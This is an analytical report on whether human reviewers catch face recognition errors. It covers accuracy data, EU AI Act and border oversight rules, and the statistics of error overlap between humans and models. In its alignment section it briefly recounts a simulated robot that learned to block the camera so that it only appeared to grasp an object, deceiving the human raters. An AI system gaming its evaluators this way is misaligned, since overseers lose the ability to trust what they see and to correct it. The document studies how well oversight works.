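# Do human reviewers catch a face recognition model's errors? Error overlap as a test of human oversight

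## Face matching by people and machines, and the human check that rules require

Face matching means deciding whether two images show the same person. A border guard compares a traveller with a passport photo, and a detective compares a frame from a security camera with custody photographs. Software now does much of this work, and a person usually checks its decisions. European law, police policies and several proposals for keeping advanced AI under control rely on that person. Will the person notice when a face recognition model is wrong?

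Human oversight of AI is easier to study in face matching than in many other jobs because researchers can know for certain which of the machine's decisions were mistakes. They can assemble match pairs (two photographs of one person) and mismatch pairs (photographs of two different people), give the same pairs to people and to models, and record which pairs each person and model gets wrong.

### How a model compares two photographs

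In *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, Noyes and Hill describe how face recognition software works. The software finds the face in an image, then processes it with a deep convolutional neural network, a model with many layers. The early layers detect lines and dots, and later layers combine these into corners, curves and larger patterns. The network learns these features, which programmers once specified by hand, from photographs labelled with the correct names. It needs a great many photographs, with several of each person in different light and from different angles. One training set, MegaFace, holds 4.7 million images of 672,000 people.

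The software's final output is a list of numbers that describes the face. To compare two photographs, the software measures the angle, or sometimes the distance, between their lists and converts it into a similarity score. A high score suggests that both photographs show the same person. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the software reports a match whenever a pair scores above it.

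No threshold removes every error unless the model is perfect. A lower threshold produces more false matches, where the model takes two people for one, and a higher threshold produces more false non-matches, where it takes one person for two. In an illustrative system described by Noyes and Hill, a threshold that accepts 10% of mismatch pairs rejects 13% of match pairs. When the threshold is raised so that the same system accepts only 1% of mismatch pairs, it rejects 30% of match pairs, and at 0.1% it rejects 53%. The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each error. At a border, a false match lets someone in on a stolen passport, while a false non-match sends an honest traveller to a queue.

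An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. The same problem arises with people, because some lean towards answering "same" and others towards "different". Researchers use two measures that allow for this. To calculate sensitivity, or d-prime, they take the share of match pairs a judge accepts and the share of mismatch pairs the judge accepts, convert each share to a position on the bell curve, and subtract the second position from the first. A judge who cannot tell matches from mismatches scores zero, however often the judge answers "same". AUC is the area under the curve that plots correct acceptances against false matches at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen match pair as more alike than a randomly chosen mismatch pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

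Passport gates make one-to-one checks. The gate compares the traveller's live image with the photograph on the passport chip and refers the traveller to an officer if the two do not match. Police mostly make one-to-many searches, in which the software compares one image with a whole database and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. Each additional photograph in the database is another chance of a false match. If a threshold lets through only one in a million pairs of photographs of different people, a search of 12 million photographs will still produce about a dozen false matches on average. Investigators often use no threshold, so the software returns the nearest faces however weak the resemblance, even when the person they want is not in the database.

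### How accurate people are

People are worse at matching unfamiliar faces than most of them expect. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) puts the usual error rate at 10% to 20% under the best conditions, meaning good frontal photographs taken on the same day with neutral expressions. The error rate is higher with realistic photographs.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office during an ordinary working day. Students came to the officers' desks with a card whose number brought up a photograph on the screen, either their own or that of another student who resembled them. The officers had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph matched. They wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones, a sensitivity of roughly 2.6. The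 test was in some ways easier than a real passport check. The photographs were only days old, and the experimenters had to choose each impostor from 17 students of the same sex, a much smaller pool than a real impostor could draw on.

Two years later the team ran a harder test, comparing new photographs of the same students with the old ones and with their official identity documents. The participants were 27 officers and 38 students from the university. Across both groups, people got 71% of match pairs and 89% of mismatch pairs right, which shows a clear lean towards answering "different". The officers took much longer to decide than the students did, but they did slightly better in only one of the four conditions, matching a face to its own official document. On a standard test, the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 30 officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the general population.

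Individual officers' accuracy varied widely around these averages. Some made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would score 50%. Length of service did not predict accuracy. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they learn little from years in the job. Nearly all had taken a short course that told them to compare faces feature by feature, but it does not seem to have helped. White and colleagues recommend using tests to select staff.

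People find familiar faces easier to match than unfamiliar ones. In *Variability in Photos of the Same Face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) asked people to sort 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities by person. British volunteers, who knew neither face, typically made seven or eight piles, while nearly all the Dutch volunteers made two. White and colleagues suspect that this ease with friends and public figures stops passport officers from realising how hard it is to match strangers' faces. It may also have misled some of the people who write oversight rules.

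### How accurate the models are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continuously tests face recognition models on large collections of government photographs. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026, when NIST listed one model from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology is one of those developers, but the figures below are for the best model in each category and the median of the field. Each row gives the share of match pairs that the model misses when its threshold is set to produce false matches at the stated rate.

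| Photographs compared | False match rate | False non-matches, best model | False non-matches, median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
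| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Twelve years of ageing barely affect the best model's accuracy, but poor photographs reduce it more. Kiosk photographs often show a face from above or cut part of it off, and with these even the best model misses one in thirty pairs that show the same person. The best and median models also differ enough in accuracy that an agency needs to know which model it has bought.

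One-to-many searches have improved too. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that by February 2023 the French company Idemia's model had scored 99.88% in searches of 12 million mugshots. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported in August that it had come first in the latest test on a database of that size, and that it had cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

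These numbers are not directly comparable with the passport officers' 14%, because NIST's mismatch pairs are strangers who share a gender and may have nothing else in common, whereas White and colleagues picked their impostors for resemblance. Still, on ordinary photographs a leading model is clearly far more accurate than an average reviewer. The reviewer could be useful if the model's rare failures fall on pairs that people find easy. If they fall on pairs that people also get wrong, the check adds cost and delay with very little benefit.

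### Where the rules rely on the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act contains the fullest legal statement of the human oversight requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The article applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by listing uses such as policing, migration and employment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

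The awareness requirement is modest. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still be subject to it. Experiments in which people see the machine's answer before giving their own can settle whether this happens.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary skill, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. It also says that the two people may come from the same organisation and that one may be the system's operator. Neither the rule nor the recital requires them to judge the faces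 before learning the system's conclusion, and they will normally know it because their task is to confirm it.

Suppose two reviewers each accept 14% of impostors, as the officers in Sydney did. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same impostor about 2% of the time, but if the same look-alikes fool them both, the figure stays close to 14%. Because both must agree before anyone acts, adding a second reviewer also means that more true identifications are rejected. If each reviewer rejects 6% of true identifications and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will reject nearly 12%. The rule's value depends on how often the reviewers make the same errors as each other and as the machine, which Article 14 does not address.

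The two-person rule is also limited to "remote" identification, which means picking people out without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page excludes verification, where the system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. On the Commission's *Biometrics* page, searching a database for a face from stadium cameras after an incident counts as remote identification, and unlocking a phone does not. The Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page treats live face recognition at a crossing point as high-risk when it checks camera feeds against connected databases, but excludes the verification of travel documents. Neither of these last two pages mentions ordinary passport gates. These gates compare one traveller with one passport, which looks like verification, and if it is, the two-person rule does not apply to them. The requirement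 can also be lifted for police and border authorities where EU or national law treats two reviewers as disproportionate.

These requirements are not yet binding. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the requirements for listed uses, including biometrics and border control, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Agencies have a year to find out whether their reviewers can perform the required check.

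Border rules have relied on human supervision for longer. The *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, issued in 2016 by the EU's border agency, Frontex, forbid unsupervised gates: "There SHALL always be an operator present". The Schengen Borders Code has a similar rule for visitors from outside the EU whose crossings are recorded in the Entry/Exit System. A border guard must monitor the results of the automated checks, authorise entry or refer the traveller for further checks, and watch for fraudulent use of the gates.

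The same Frontex guidelines make an operator compulsory, but they acknowledge that the face verification performance of officers "is unknown" and say that this prevents a full comparison between gates and manual desks. They call for an academic study.

The layout of the gates makes false matches harder for operators to correct than false non-matches. When the software rejects a traveller, an officer takes over and compares the face with the passport, so a false non-match has a fair chance of being corrected. When the software accepts an impostor, the gate opens without an alarm, and the operator has to spot the problem on a monitor while other travellers pass. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, point out that this arrangement assumes operators' decisions "occur independent of the system output". They also cite reports that working gates had turned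 away large numbers of genuine travellers and had let through some glaring mismatches, including men travelling on women's passports, which an attentive operator should easily notice.

Agencies could learn from their own records if they kept them well. The British report *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021* found that staff kept manual logs of faults and incidents poorly and inconsistently, which made patterns hard to find. The Home Office replied that a central system records everything accurately. Even a perfect incident log would omit any impostor whom neither the gate nor the operator noticed.

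Police forces describe the safeguard differently, saying that a match is only a lead. The New York Police Department's 2020 policy lets officers use a face recognition result to start enquiries, but the result alone does not give them probable cause for an arrest. South Wales Police, whose early trials Noyes and Hill describe, used the software in two ways. Cameras scanned a crowd, and the system alerted an officer to a possible match. If the officer decided that the match looked right, they could stop the person and ask for a name and identification. In investigations, the software returned the 200 most similar custody photographs and an officer looked through them.

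The street stop has an advantage because a name and a document are evidence from outside the photograph. Reviewing a candidate list may add only a second opinion about the same face. Treating matches as leads protects people only if the later steps are independent of the match, and police in the United States have wrongly arrested several people after searches covered by such policies. Police forces also usually do not know how often their reviewers err. Noyes and Hill found few reports on how these systems perform in practice, and those few often took the officer's verdict as the truth, which counts a false match as a success if the reviewer approves it.

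NIST (2019) described the cases that most need a human reviewer. For at least 5% of images, a search often ranks the right face first, but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one, and "human adjudication becomes necessary". The models have improved a great deal since, but the cases that remain will tend to be hard ones, with faces that are blurred, badly lit or half turned away. NIST's reasoning shows that the score cannot decide these cases, but it does not show that a person can.

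### The same assumption in AI alignment

Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and much of it depends on people recognising bad behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated agent, asked which clip was better, and trained the agent on a model of their answers. This worked on many tasks, but in one case OpenAI described, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters could not see the error, so their ratings did not correct it.

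Later proposals try to strengthen the human judge. *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests using AI assistants to help people evaluate work too complex for them to assess alone. Its premise is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Both papers present these claims as assumptions to test.

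Face matching is a severe test of the first premise because a reviewer who checks a verdict of "same person" has to repeat the whole task, with the same two photographs and usually less skill than the model. Checking a mathematical proof, by contrast, can be much easier than finding one. The machine saves the reviewer real work only in a one-to-many search, where it cuts millions of faces down to a short list, but comparing the faces on that list is no easier. Poor results from face reviewers would therefore count against relying on human oversight where checking is as hard as the original task, which may be true of many judgements about an AI system's output. They would not show that oversight fails where checking is easier.

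### Ben Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green has made the broadest case against these rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded from the experimental literature that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". People follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and do not reliably tell the two apart. Green also argues that a human check that does not work still reassures the public, which helps governments adopt tools they might otherwise have had to defend or abandon. It also shifts the blame for failures from the agency that bought the system and the company that sold it to the official who uses it.

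Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision before they use it, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

Johann Laux (2023) gives the best reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. He agrees that overseers are unreliable but treats this as a problem of institutional design. Rules can assume that the overseer may be incompetent or badly motivated and build in checks accordingly. The passport study gives this some support. The average officer is a poor safeguard, but a few officers made no errors, and an agency could select people like them. A person at the gate also has to notice that the camera is broken, deal with a frightened child, or hear a traveller's explanation, and an experiment on pairs of photographs doesn't measure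 how well they do this.

This is a good argument for keeping people at the gate, but it does not fully answer Green. The claim that selected and well-organised reviewers will catch the model's errors is a prediction that agencies can test, and Green's complaint is that they have been allowed not to. An agency may reasonably keep its operators to deal with malfunctions, but it should not also count them as a defence against impostors until it has tested whether they can detect them.

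## Catch rate, wrong overrides and error overlap in numbers

A human check improves on a face recognition model only if the reviewer, on their own, would correctly judge cases the model gets wrong, sticks to those judgments after seeing the model's answers, and leaves the model's correct answers alone.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. An officer who is good at matching faces may still defer to the model, and a confident one may overrule it ten times for every mistake caught. Each also needs its own test. An experiment in which people judge alone can show only whether they would have been right. To learn how people use the model's answer, researchers have to show it to them. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) reports one such experiment. According to a summary by ICREA (2025), a Catalan research institution,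 a malfunctioning model could harm people's accuracy more than a good model helped it, particularly when the task was hard.

A reviewer can also miss an error without following bad advice. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give the example of an operator who fails to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. They suspect that the usual label, "over-reliance", reflects a misunderstanding of such failures. An impostor walking through an open passport gate is a case of this kind.

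### What review gains and what it costs

Call the machine's error rate p, the catch rate c and the wrong override rate o. Review corrects a share p·c of all decisions and spoils a share (1 − p)·o, so accuracy changes by

p·c − (1 − p)·o

If a machine gets 2% of 10,000 pairs wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the 200 errors corrects 160. If the reviewer also changes 1% of the 9,800 correct answers, that adds 98 errors, for a net gain of 62 correct answers. At 2%, the reviewer adds 196 errors, and the agency would have done better without the check. The gain is zero when the wrong override rate o equals p·c/(1 − p), where p is the machine's error rate and c is the reviewer's catch rate. Here that is 0.016/0.98, or about 1.6%.

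As the model improves, the reviewer can wrongly override a smaller share of its correct answers before review lowers accuracy. With an error rate of 0.2% and the same catch rate, the limit is about 0.16% of correct answers, or one in 620.

Very few people match strangers' faces that well. In the second Sydney passport test, people got 29% of match pairs and 11% of mismatch pairs wrong, which is 20% on an equal mix. If a reviewer with that error rate checks the machine with the 2% error rate, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 2,120 of the 10,000 pairs. The reviewer will be right on 160 of those and the machine on 1,960. For review to raise accuracy, the reviewer has to be more than twelve times as likely to overrule the machine when the reviewer is right as when the reviewer is wrong. A reviewer might manage this by overruling the machine only when very sure, but overruling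 it at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 98% to 80%.

That last result doesn't depend on which pairs the reviewer and the machine each get wrong, because every final answer is then the reviewer's own. For a more selective reviewer, the overlap between the two sets of errors limits how many of the machine's errors they could correct, however well they chose when to override it.

Agencies often send a reviewer only the pairs that the model has declared matches. The same formula applies, with p replaced by the share of declared matches that are false. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers false matches made by four commercial models, mixed with true matches, without revealing the models' decisions. At the strictest threshold setting tested, the volunteers rejected about 79% of the false matches but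 also failed to recognise 33% of the true ones. If reviewers at work behaved the same way, checking declared matches would produce more correct answers than accepting them all only where over 29% of those matches were false. The share could easily be higher than that in a police search that returns the nearest faces with no threshold, but it should be far lower at a working passport gate.

The 33% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Edakoth and colleagues chose the true matches that scored lowest above their strictest threshold. They also showed the volunteers three mismatched pairs for every matched pair, which may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different".

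Some errors also do more harm than others. If 1% of declared matches are false, a reviewer with these rates turns away about 41 genuine people for every impostor stopped. A border agency might accept that, but a shop probably wouldn't. The agency should multiply each side of the formula by the harm done by the corresponding error, and disclose the ratio of harms it assumed.

### How often both get the same pair wrong

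If the reviewer's error rate when judging alone is h, and the two sets of errors are independent, both fail on a share p·h of pairs. In general they fail together on

p·h + covariance

The extra term comes from the definition of covariance. For each pair, the machine scores 1 if it gets the pair wrong and 0 if not, and the reviewer is scored the same way. The product of the two scores is 1 only where both fail, so its average is the joint failure rate. Covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, and the product of the averages is p·h. The joint failure rate is therefore exactly p·h plus the covariance, for any machine, any reviewer and any set of pairs.

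Dividing the joint failure rate by p gives the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer also makes. The remaining share is the catch rate for a reviewer judging alone. The rate falls if seeing the machine's answer leads the reviewer to abandon a correct judgement.

People usually report covariance as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying a correlation r by √(p(1 − p)·h(1 − h)) converts it back into a covariance. For a machine that errs on 2% of pairs and a reviewer who errs on 20%, the multiplier is 0.056.

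If their errors are uncorrelated, the model and the reviewer both fail on 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4% of pairs. The reviewer then makes 20% of the model's errors and could catch the other 80%. If the correlation is 0.2, which most fields would consider weak, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.056 = 0.0112, and the joint failure rate rises to 0.4% + 1.12% = 1.52%. The reviewer then makes 76% of the model's errors, and the catch rate falls to 24%.

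A small correlation lowers the catch rate so much because the correlation cannot get much larger. The machine is wrong on 2% of pairs, so the reviewer and the machine can both be wrong on at most 2%. The covariance therefore cannot exceed 0.02 − 0.004 = 0.016, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.016/0.056, or about 0.29. At that maximum, the reviewer makes all of the machine's errors and many others. A correlation of 0.2 is most of the way there. In this example, each additional 0.01 of correlation lowers the catch rate by 2.8 percentage points.

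The maximum possible correlation also depends on the model's error rate. If the same reviewer checks a model that errs on 0.2% of pairs, a correlation of only 0.09 means the reviewer catches none of the model's errors.

### Why separate judges fail on the same cases

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that face recognition errors occur in challenging cases, where people may be unable to correct them. Software engineers faced much the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its supporters expected it to be very reliable because they assumed that versions written separately would fail independently.

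In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th version. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed.

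Comparing individual pairs of programs shows that a checker's accuracy doesn't determine how many of another program's errors it would catch. Version 3, from Virginia, was right on 99.8% of the million tests. Version 25, from Irvine, failed 97 times, and version 3 failed on 94 of the same tests, so it would have caught only three of version 25's errors. Yet the correlation between the two programs' failures is only about 0.20. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times, never on a test that version 3 failed, so version 3 would have caught all 260 errors.

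Programmers can make the same mistake without copying each other. The program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer handled only one of those cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody. Alternatively, testing may remove the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones. If something similar happens as developers improve face recognition models, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that people make too.

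Critics of the experiment noted that the programmers were students and the programs were short, at most about a thousand lines. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused supporters of the method of misstating what the experiment had done. Redundancy did improve reliability in the experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, though less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

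Two NASA researchers had already worked out why. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programmers who might write a given program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that particular input is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

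average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it cannot be negative. Two programs picked at random from this population therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the condition, which is the same for both coins, is picked at random for each toss. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses (the average of 16% and 36%), rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. Although neither coin affects the other, seeing one tail makes the 60% condition more likely, and so makes a second tail more likely.

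The difference is tiny here because the two conditions are so alike. It becomes very large when most inputs are easy and a few are hard, as in face matching. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs, in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%. When one fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

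A person and a neural network differ far more than two programmers do, so a single measure of difficulty won't work for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions. This covariance depends on whether inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other.

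Applied to faces, the model explains how a reviewer with 80% accuracy can miss most of a machine's errors. Suppose one pair in ten is hard, for example because it shows two look-alikes or one person before and after a long illness. The machine fails on 20% of the hard pairs and none of the others, for an overall error rate of 2%. The reviewer fails on 65% of the hard pairs and 15% of the rest, or 20% overall. Within each group, the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. The reviewer still catches only 35% of the machine's errors, because all of those errors are on hard pairs.

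Edakoth and colleagues found evidence that mismatch pairs that are hard for models are also hard for people. They sorted the pairs into three bands by the strictest model threshold each would pass. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. A stricter threshold therefore reduces false matches but leaves the reviewer with the more difficult ones.

Covariance is negative when people find the machine's errors easier to judge than the average pair, which is the best case for human oversight. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation between difficulty functions for the Knight and Leveson programs, and a negative one for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call rather contrived. In face matching, the men whom gates let through on women's passports are an example of errors that people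 find easier. If a model's mistakes were mainly of that kind, reviewers would do better than independence predicts.

Negative covariance can also arise from a bias towards one answer. The people in the second Sydney test leaned towards answering "different", so they were right on 89% of mismatch pairs but only 71% of match pairs. Suppose they check a machine whose errors are all false matches, and these are no harder than other mismatch pairs. They will catch 89% of the errors, against an overall accuracy of 80%. The covariance is negative because the reviewers often say "different", which is the right answer for all of these errors, and not because they are especially good at finding machine errors. If the machine's errors were all false non-matches, the same people would catch 71%. A tester should therefore calculate the overlap separately for match pairs and mismatch pairs.

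### What the different measures hide

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude that the dependence between two versions "cannot simply be assumed, but must be measured". The same data can look alarming or harmless depending on which of several measures researchers use. The table gives the possible results for a machine that errs on 2% of pairs and a reviewer who errs on 20%.

| Correlation (phi) | Both wrong, per 10,000 pairs | Multiple of the independent rate | Kappa | Catch rate, judging alone |
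|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07 (lowest possible) | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 100% |
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 96 | 2.4 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.20 | 152 | 3.8 | 0.11 | 24% |
| 0.29 (highest possible) | 200 | 5 | 0.15 | 0% |

The catch rate is the number an agency most needs and the easiest to understand, but it can badly mislead without the wrong override rate beside it. A reviewer who answers "different" to every pair catches all of the machine's false matches but also rejects every honest traveller. The catch rate also depends on how hard the machine's errors were to spot, so a figure from one model at one threshold may not hold for another model or threshold.

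The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to right-or-wrong scores, as in the examples above. It treats the two judges symmetrically, although an overseer and a machine have different roles. Its highest possible value depends on both error rates, so anyone who reports phi should also report that maximum. Eckhardt and Lee had a more fundamental objection to summarising overlap in a single correlation, which is that the chance of a shared failure varies from input to input, and an average can hide a small group of inputs on which every judge fails.

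Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a measure called error consistency, or kappa. They count how often two judges are both right or both wrong, subtract the agreement that independent judges with the same accuracies would reach by chance, and divide by the most that the agreement could exceed chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

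They devised it to find out whether people and neural networks recognise objects in the same way. On altered images, such as outlines and silhouettes, networks made errors much like one another's, but the networks' consistency with people was little above chance. They took this as a sign that people and networks use very different strategies.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that kappa can never be high when two judges differ greatly in accuracy, and that it is zero whenever one of them is perfect. A low kappa is therefore not a reliable sign that oversight works. In the face matching example, independent judges would agree on 78.8% of pairs. If the reviewer shared every one of the machine's errors, agreement would rise only to 82%, and kappa to 0.15. Kappa is easiest to interpret when the two judges are equally accurate. It then equals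 the share of answers that one judge would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. Leading face recognition models and ordinary reviewers are far from equally accurate.

Some researchers instead rank the pairs by difficulty for people, using the share who get each one wrong, and for the machine, using how close it came to an error, and then correlate the two rankings. This uses more of the data because it includes near misses as well as errors. But if the machine gets 20 pairs in 1,000 wrong, the other 980 largely determine the correlation, which could be high without showing much about the 20 errors a reviewer is there to catch. A ranking based on many people's answers also describes the average reviewer, and the officer on duty may be much better or worse.

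The safest course is to publish four counts: pairs the machine and the reviewer both got right, pairs only the machine got wrong, pairs only the reviewer got wrong, and pairs both got wrong. If these counts are given separately for match and mismatch pairs, readers can calculate the catch rate, phi and kappa.

### How many machine errors a test needs

If the machine errs on 2% of the pairs in a 1,000-pair test, the catch rate is based on only 20 cases. In general, the uncertainty in a catch rate depends on how many machine errors the reviewers saw, and pairs the machine got right do not reduce it.

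Take a real result. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, found that panels of three people, judging alone, missed 6 of 126 false matches, or 4.8%. Wilson's 95% confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If m is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, its ends are

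[m + z²/2n ± z·√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With m = 0.048 and n = 126, this comes to 0.061 ± 0.039, or 2.2% to 10.0%, so the panels' true catch rate on errors like these could be from 90% to about 98%.

That is precise enough for most purposes. The wrong override rate is harder to estimate precisely enough, because even a very small rate can cancel the benefit of review. In the same study, panels made up of other people made no mistakes on 90 mismatch pairs that the models had correctly rejected. The interval for their wrong override rate still extends to about 4%, well above the 1.6% at which review stopped helping in the earlier example. To lower that upper limit to 1.6%, the panels would have needed to review about 230 correct machine answers without wrongly overriding any.

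An agency planning a test can estimate the number of machine errors it needs as z²·c(1 − c)/d², where c is the catch rate it expects and d is the margin of error it accepts. For a catch rate near 80%, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 60 errors and a margin of five requires about 250. For a catch rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, the numbers are about 100 and 380.

Good models rarely make errors, so finding 250 false matches at a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 25 million pairs of photographs of different people. About 7,000 photographs, each of a different person, produce nearly that many pairs, and the model can search them automatically. The reviewers need to see only the false matches, mixed with enough correct answers to measure wrong overrides. Engineers of life-critical software can't collect failures this way. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility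 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extraordinarily rare, no feasible experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

Estimating kappa also requires a large sample. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. In the face matching example, kappa differs by only 0.19 between the best possible case and total overlap.

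The number of distinct cases also matters. The 801 volunteers in the Edakoth experiment made over 7,000 judgements about false matches, but these covered only 33 distinct pairs of faces, and the 21% figure for the strictest band comes from nine pairs. That many volunteers give a good idea of how much reviewers differ, but nine pairs are a weak basis for predicting how reviewers will do on a model's next false match. The Estévez-Almenzar study, by contrast, covers 126 distinct errors, but only three people judged each. An agency that wants to predict its own catch rate needs a few hundred distinct errors from the model it uses, at the threshold it sets, and enough of its own staff to see how much the best and worst reviewers differ.

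## Comparing human and machine errors when each judges alone

To find out whether people would be right where a model is wrong, a tester has both judge the same pairs of photographs independently, then counts the pairs that the model got wrong but people got right.

The test needs a reliable answer key. If a photograph is labeled with the wrong name, the model and the reviewer may both judge the pair correctly and still appear to have made the same mistake. The test also needs pairs that the model got right. On a set made up only of the model's errors, the model scores zero, so people would look better even if they were guessing. Because model errors are rare, a tester can show people all of them plus a small sample of the pairs it got right, and weight each sampled pair to represent the many left out.

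### False matches and false non-matches

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues ran this test on two published face recognition networks, IR50 and LightCNN. The photographs showed 600 people, half of them women, with equal numbers of faces labelled Asian, Black and White. On 5,460 pairs, IR50 made 231 errors and LightCNN made 269. These error rates of 4% to 5% are far above those of leading commercial models. The researchers set the threshold at the midpoint of the similarity scale, which gives false matches and false non-matches equal weight.

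At least one network was wrong on 363 pairs. People recruited online judged these and another 180 pairs that both networks had got right (half match, half mismatch). Three people judged each pair, one White, one Black and one Asian. They answered on a five-point scale from "No" to "Yes", and the researchers averaged the three answers into one verdict. The last column of the table shows how many of the 363 pairs these panels also got wrong.

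| | IR50 wrong | LightCNN wrong | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Panel also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False non-matches | 160 | 181 | 104 | 237 | about 71 to 98 (30% to 41%) |
| False matches | 71 | 88 | 33 | 126 | 6 (5%) |
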